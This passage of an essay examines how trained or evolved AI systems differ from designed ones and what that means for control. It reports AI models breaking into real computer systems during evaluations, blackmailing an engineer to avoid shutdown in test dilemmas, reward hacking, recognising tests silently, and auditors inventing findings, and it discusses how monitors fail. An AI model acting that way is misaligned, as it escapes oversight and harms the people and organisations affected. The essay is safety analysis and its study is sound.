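Researchers disagree about whether the larger changes damage what a model already knows. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found changes about a thousand times as large as GRPO's after 500 steps, and suggests that they may cause such damage. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the improvement on the task came from a small share of the changes, the larger ones. Their models kept most of their other abilities when trained with suitable settings, and the researchers attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training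 sets.

Ba and colleagues did find one consistent difference in behaviour. After training on easy mathematics problems, GRPO models were right on their first attempt more often than the untrained model, but in 15 of 18 comparisons they were less likely to find a correct answer within 16 or 32 attempts. The evolution strategy improved both measures on average. So the choice of search method can affect how varied a model's answers are, even when people supply the same starting model, data and score.

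Evolution strategies still take a lot of computing to train a model from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model with populations of up to 1,048,576. It predicted text slightly better than a comparison model trained by backpropagation, but took about 180 times as many hours of computing. The two models had different architectures, and the comparison model used only the simplest form of gradient descent, so the results don't isolate the effect of the training method. The successful fine-tuning runs with 30 copies all started from models that gradient descent had already trained.

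### Grown or built

Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah as saying that trained AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, as a gardener chooses the species, the soil and the trellis, but can't predict or easily explain the exact structure that results. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect artificial superintelligence to kill everyone. According to a review in Lawfare, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) traces much of the danger to AI systems being "grown, not crafted".

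This description is accurate for the weights and the mechanisms they form, but it can mislead if readers take it to mean that everything about the result is unpredictable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error in predicting a body of code that was not in its training data, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. As with Lenski's bacteria, the overall rate of improvement was much easier to predict than the particular changes behind it.

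Grown mechanisms can sometimes be explained. Amodei describes how researchers traced how a model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One internal feature represented Dallas and activated another for Texas, which led to Austin. Anthropic had also found more than 30 million features in one model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion. Biologists can similarly explain many small circuits in bacteria but not the whole cell.

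Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection. As *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* summarises their case, evolution selected people only for reproduction, yet people use condoms, so training a system for a goal need not make it want that goal. A related argument is that AI abilities will leap suddenly, in a "sharp left turn", as human abilities did when culture began to develop rapidly.

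Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects this second use of the analogy. Animals take billions of learning steps during their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and selection changes the genes only slightly in each generation. On his account, humans advanced so quickly because culture let each generation keep what the last had learned. AI training has no similar loss to overcome, because each step already starts from the weights left by the previous one.

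*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that Pope's history is misleading. Other animals also learn from one another, as when young songbirds copy the songs of adults, so the ability to pass on learning can't by itself explain why only humans advanced so rapidly. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to his broader conclusion that evolution should play no part in AI forecasts, because if understanding a historical case made it useless as evidence, almost no comparison with the past would be usable.

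Pope is right that AI training lacks the particular bottleneck he describes, but as those who replied to him point out, this doesn't rule out a leap from some other cause. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company that critics accuse of endangering the world, argue more generally in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares rely too heavily on parables and analogies in place of evidence.

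*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* suggests comparing training with animal breeding rather than natural selection. This fits better in one respect, since breeders have an aim. But breeding still differs from gradient descent in two of the main ways that natural selection does, because breeders act on genes indirectly and learn little from each animal.

The argument about condoms requires only that a system could pass a test for reasons its trainers did not intend, not a full analogy between training and evolution. The two skull-drawing networks produced the same output but worked very differently inside, which is direct evidence that performance doesn't determine how a network works. Neither these networks nor evolution shows that trained systems tend to acquire dangerous goals.

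### The existence-proof argument

Jurvetson treated evolution as an existence proof for complexity. Others have used it to argue that people can build human-level AI. David Chalmers gave a version in 2010, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same kind of argument decades earlier. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Evolution had no foresight and was not aiming at intelligence.
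3. People can achieve by a directed process whatever a blind process achieved, with no more effort.
4. People have, or will have, the resources that this effort requires.
5. People can therefore build an AI with human-level intelligence.

If the conclusion means only that the laws of physics permit such a machine, the existence of human brains supports it without any premise about evolution. The argument is interesting if "can" means "can within a foreseeable time", and it then depends on the last two premises.

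Engineers could plausibly find intelligence more efficiently than evolution did, but this is not certain. They can select for it directly, while much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to disease. But a directed search can do worse than an undirected one, as experiments with robots in a maze showed. Evolution also had a whole planet as its test environment, which engineers would have to simulate or replace.

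In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom challenged the inference that intelligence must be easy to evolve because it evolved on Earth. Suppose intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten, or on only one in a billion billion. In a large enough universe, intelligent observers would exist in either case, and all of them would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet. Our existence may therefore tell us very little about how lucky evolution had to be. How much it tells us depends on a disputed question in probability. On one view, called the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which restores support for the idea that intelligence evolves easily.

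Octopuses provide some evidence that partly avoids the problem. They can solve puzzles, although their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Our existence didn't require octopuses to become clever, so their intelligence suggests that evolution can produce that level of ability fairly easily once animals have nerves. It doesn't show that evolving from there to human intelligence is easy.

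The timing of evolution on Earth is another clue to how many unlikely steps it required. Evolution may have had to pass n steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all n happen in time, they would divide the habitable period into n + 1 intervals of equal average length, the last being the time that remains after the final step. The Earth may be habitable for about 5 billion years, of which about 1 billion remain. That fits roughly four such steps, though one planet is a very small sample. Steps such as the origin of life would matter little for AI, because engineers don't have to repeat them.

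Researchers also tried to estimate how much computing a repeat of evolution would take. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered simulating all the nervous systems that had existed over a billion years. To finish within a year, a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 3 × 10^16. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra put the total at about 10^41 operations and used it as a high estimate in a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Neither estimate included all the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment.

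These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because AI developers took a route that needs far less computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, about 200 trillion times fewer than Cotra's figure. Trained models now write large programs and prove difficult theorems, including the machine-checked theorems about software libraries described earlier. Premise 4 therefore no longer depends on having enough computing power to replay evolution.

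These successes also avoid the objection from observer selection. People would have existed to see the outcome whether or not training neural networks had worked, so its success is ordinary evidence about what such training can do.

But language models had a head start that evolution lacked, because their training data contain thousands of years of human discoveries, explained in languages that people had already developed. The models of how new genes evolve showed that a search is much easier when it starts near its target, and human writing provides such a start. AlphaZero, a program from 2017, learned superhuman chess and Go without any human games, but people gave it the rules and a clear definition of winning. Nobody has yet shown how much computing it would take to get from a bare environment to human-level general intelligence without drawing on human knowledge.

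## Control and safety under each way of building AI

Training has produced very capable systems whose inner workings nobody chose, and many people infer that such systems must be hard to control. Spelled out, the argument runs from a system's origin to its makers' power over it:

1. Search, including gradient descent, produces inner workings that nobody chose.
2. People do not understand workings that nobody chose.
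3. People cannot reliably control what they do not understand.
4. Systems produced by search are therefore harder to control than designed ones.

*Control* here means that a system does what its operators intend, and that they can stop or correct it when it does not.

Premise 1 is broadly true of trained networks. Premise 2 holds only until somebody works out the mechanisms, as Alon did for small circuits in bacteria. How far researchers can do this for AI is an empirical question.

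Premise 3 is false as a general rule. People rode horses for thousands of years before anyone knew what a neuron was. A rider relies on how the horse has behaved before, and on reins and fences in case it behaves differently. Understanding doesn't guarantee control either. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program he had written that copied itself from computer to computer across the early Internet. He knew what each part did. Administrators could have blocked the program by making a machine pretend it already had a copy, so he made the program install another copy one time in seven anyway. That was far too often, and within hours copies had clogged thousands of machines.

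A weaker version of premise 3 is more plausible, namely that people who don't understand a system can rely on it only in conditions like those in which they have tested it.

### What testing can establish

If a model misbehaves with probability p on each use, the chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 10,000 clean tests the true rate could still be about 1 in 3,300. At a million uses a day, that is about 300 failures a day. Ruling out more than one failure a day with the same confidence would take about three million clean tests.

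This calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, and they may not be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without Internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real Internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A failure rate can't be calculated from these numbers, because in most of the transcripts the models had no opportunity to break into a real system.

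Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The containment was flawed, and the models were not trained well enough to stay within bounds without it.

A system may also behave differently under test, as Ofria's digital organisms did when they stopped replicating in his test environment. Developers have partly relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

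Developers increasingly use one model to audit another, which allows far more tests but creates a second system that somebody has to check. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to find hidden behaviours that they had planted in other models. When they rewarded it for how worrying its findings looked, or for naming the hidden behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and by including some targets with nothing to find. The small auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model. However, they cite a benchmark on which existing auditing systems mostly failed against models that researchers had hardened against auditing.

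Before the break-ins came to light, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. The two judgments are consistent, since good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about models with abilities that nobody has yet been able to test.

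### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal from the design side tries to do without an understanding of the AI's insides. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe a family of methods with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
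- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is correct, or a proof that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

Suppose a neural network chooses doses for an insulin pump. In the world model, one unit of insulin lowers this patient's blood sugar by at most 3 millimoles per litre, and the meter is wrong by at most 0.5. Under the specification, blood sugar must not fall below 4. If the meter reads 8.5, the true value is at least 8, and a dose of d units leaves at least 8 − 3d. This is at least 4 if d is at most 4/3. The verifier can therefore pass any dose up to 1.33 units and block anything larger, regardless of how the network works or whether it was designed, trained or evolved.

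The guarantee is only as good as the other two components. If the patient has just been for a run, a unit of insulin may lower blood sugar by more than 3, in which case the proof is valid but relies on an inaccurate model of the patient. The specification also has a gap, because a pump that never delivered any insulin would satisfy it while the patient's blood sugar rose to dangerous levels.

The chance of a violation is at most the chance that one occurs with a correct world model, plus the chance that the world model is wrong. If the first is one in a million and the second is one in a hundred, the limit is about one in a hundred, and a better proof can't bring it below that. With guaranteed safe AI, people therefore still have to understand the world the AI acts on, rather than the AI itself.

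This is manageable for an insulin pump. A general assistant answers medical questions, writes software and drafts letters, and it affects the world largely through what people do after reading its answers. The world model would have to predict how people react, and the specification would have to state which consequences count as harm, but nobody knows how to write either one. Andrew Dickson makes a related objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that fields such as biology lack the accurate and complete models that a strong proof about the physical world would need.

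Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible world models, specifications and verifiers from weak to strong, so a developer could start with a modest version. A developer could also verify only the actions that matter most, such as commands to a power grid, and rely on other safeguards against harmful conversations. Such selective verification seems the most promising use of the idea, particularly now that AI has made proofs easier to produce.

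For general systems, developers have turned to specifications in ordinary language. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends its models to have. No verifier can prove that a model conforms to a document that uses words like "wisdom", and Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. The document is more like a breeder's written description of the ideal dog than an engineer's blueprint, because it specifies the aim but not the mechanism, which training produces.

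### Reverse-engineering a trained model

Designers understand a system before they build it, and researchers can try to gain the same understanding of a neural network after training it. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how the parts of a network produce its behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a classic statement of the aim by Elhage and colleagues, who compared it to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. They hoped that this would explain existing safety problems and perhaps even let people anticipate those of models not yet built.

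Two leading teams no longer put that aim first. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure its progress directly. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these interact, but a complete account of a model has proved difficult to produce. The team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months, including forensic investigations of why a model misbehaved.

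Partial tools have advanced faster. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a model's internal activity into English using two copies of the model:

1. The first copy receives a list of numbers, the activity at one point inside the original model, and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
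3. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry the information.

During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output. An auditor who read only the outputs would have missed this. The method has a weakness, because nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true. Two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

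Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It averages measurements from many positions in a text, some of which are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the measurements into clusters and gave little or no weight to the clusters that produced poor readings. This version identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's production monitors already rely on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

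Some researchers think the teams gave up on full understanding too soon. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, examined neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B. According to a summary of his essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), about 90% seemed to have one main function and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that holds generally, whole networks may be easier to understand than most researchers assumed, though Africa calls this a working hypothesis for now. The result doesn't rule out the fracturing that Kumar and colleagues found in their trained skull network, since several neurons could each have a single clear function and still duplicate one another. An explanation that fits a neuron's response to ordinary text may also fail in the unusual situations where control matters most.

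Designers can also impose some structure without first understanding what is inside it. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. The usual remedy is to penalise any cheating that a monitor flags, but this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from the flagged attempts, but store what it learns from them in a separate set of weights, which they delete after training.

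Deleting these weights could prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor had never detected, without removing the model's ability to do the task. Perhaps the separate weights already supplied most of the cheating, so training put little pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. Still, the method gives people a module with a known boundary inside a trained network, though nobody specified its contents.

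### Training that carries over to new situations

If nobody can write a complete specification or read a model's mechanisms in full, much of the model's safety depends on whether good behaviour taught in one setting extends to others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one blackmailed somebody, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

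| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with answers that behave well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that also give ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

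In the last row's data, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples look much less like the test than those in the other rows. Training on them still matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broad automated assessment of its behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score without lowering misbehaviour in audits that the training had not targeted. Developers who did this could no longer rely on the test to warn them of misbehaviour, most of which would remain.

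The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the final step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mainly of conversations, while the dilemmas required it to act through software tools. They think the model therefore fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this explanation, it behaved worse in one of the tests when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The team then trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail. With a large set of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65%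 to 19%, and similar improvements persisted after later reinforcement learning.

So people can shape a trained system's behaviour well beyond the examples they write. But the researchers found the best data by trying many variants, which is closer to search than to design. Lindsey is also more cautious, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

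### Why traits spread during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers choose how attempts are scored, but training often reinforces habits they didn't intend. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait spread. They tested it on several training set-ups and hope it will replace what have so far been mostly verbal arguments.

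The basic arithmetic of selection is much older and comes from biology. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives it in the form of the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[wΔz]/w̄.

Here z measures the trait, w is the score, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when attempts with more of the trait score higher. The second covers any change in the trait as it passes to the next round. If the trait is simply present in a share p of attempts, and these score r₁ on average while the others score r₀, the first term becomes

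p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)/w̄.

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts cheat and earn an average reward of 0.9, while honest attempts earn 0.6. The average across all attempts is 0.63, so one round of selection that copies attempts in proportion to their reward raises the share that cheat by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3/0.63, or about 4 percentage points. The rise would be about half a point if cheating started at 1%, and ten points if it started at 50%. A trait that never appears can't spread. Real training adjusts weights instead of copying attempts, and only some reinforcement learning methods follow this kind of formula, so these numbers are only an illustration.

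The habits a model has before reinforcement learning therefore matter. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a simple model in which behaviours that are already common gain the most. If real training works similarly, training a model on constitution documents and stories is a sensible way to intervene, because it changes the habits the model has when reinforcement learning begins.

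Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every kind of task. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, working out what the grader wants and providing it. In an example invented to show why, honest work starts with a weight of 1, a trick that works in only one kind of task starts at 0.1, and reward-seeking starts at 0.001. Each round of practice multiplies a strategy's weight relative to honest work by 1.5 if the strategy works in that round.

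After 20 rounds on one kind of task, the trick has a weight of about 330 and reward-seeking about 3.3, so reward-seeking accounts for only 1% of behaviour. If the 20 rounds are instead divided among ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets two rounds and reaches a weight of only 0.225. Reward-seeking is rewarded in all 20 rounds, so it again reaches 3.3 and now accounts for 73% of behaviour. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model: even if reward-seeking is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate.

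This is awkward for developers, because variety in training also helps good behaviour carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training with more varied instructions and with descriptions of tools the model didn't need substantially reduced misbehaviour. Varied training may favour general habits, good or bad, in which case its effect depends on which habits are rewarded most.

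Experiments on real models have given different results on how far reward-seeking develops. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and used invented documents to teach them that the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred something else. The later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a model with different training, so it limits how far the o3 result can be generalized but does not overturn it.

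By measuring such pressures, developers can gain some control over a model without knowing its mechanisms. Similarly, a breeder who sees that fast horses also tend to be bad-tempered can change which ones she breeds from without knowing any genetics. But she has to notice the temper first, and developers can likewise measure only the traits they have thought of.

### Creativity and control in open-ended search

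Open-ended search lacks even the human-written objective that ordinary training has. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that this creates a tension between creativity and control. Such a search is useful because it finds things nobody foresaw. People can't forbid those things in advance, and restricting the search to results they can predict would remove the reason for using it.

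Restrictions may also block the route to something harmless. For example, a rule that discarded damaged organisms would have blocked the path one population of Lenski's digital organisms took to its most complex function. Cutting a system off from the Internet should block fewer such routes, because it restricts what the system's products can reach without restricting their form. However, the break-ins by Claude show that such a barrier can fail through an ordinary mistake.

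*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts recent systems into three stages by what people still keep fixed. In the first, agents change in response to one another, while the tasks and scoring stay the same. In the second, the tasks and feedback change too. In the third, the system also revises the rules by which it changes. The paper presents this as a route to open-endedness and lists safety and control among the unsolved problems. Each stage gives up something that people could have used for control. With fixed tasks and scoring, a developer can compare this month's agents with last month's, but if those have changed too, a higher score may be weak evidence that the agents have improved.

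Agents in self-improving systems have already raised their scores without doing the task. Liu and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback, or a test that does not match the real aim, can misdirect the whole process, with errors accumulating from one round to the next. If each revision independently had a 1% chance of introducing an unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one such fault after 100 revisions would be about 63%.

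In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues propose that people, helped by other AI systems, oversee the search while it runs instead of judging only its results. They also favour limits on what the search may explore, and tests that change as the system does. Continuous oversight suits this kind of search because a list of dangers written at the start will go out of date. However, a search can produce variants much faster than people can examine them, and AI overseers may have the same blind spots as the systems they watch. A simpler safeguard is an archive of ancestors, like the one the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps, which lets people trace a fault to the change that introduced it and return to an earlier version.

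Novelty search can also help defend AI models. Zong and colleagues describe several projects in which one model looks for prompts that make another misbehave, while the second learns to resist them. Attackers tend to settle on a few tricks that work, so one project stops rewarding attacks that have already been found, and the attacker has to keep producing new kinds. This can reveal dangers that no designer would have listed.

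Open-ended search might also make its products easier to control. Single weights controlled meaningful features in the skull network bred on Picbreeder, but not in its trained counterpart. If the same were true of large models, people would give up some control over what the search produced but gain control over the resulting model, because they could find the part responsible for an unwanted behaviour and change it without disturbing the rest.

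The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from three small pictures and nobody has bred a language model this way. A network could be well organised and still pursue something harmful, so somebody would still have to look inside it and decide what to change.
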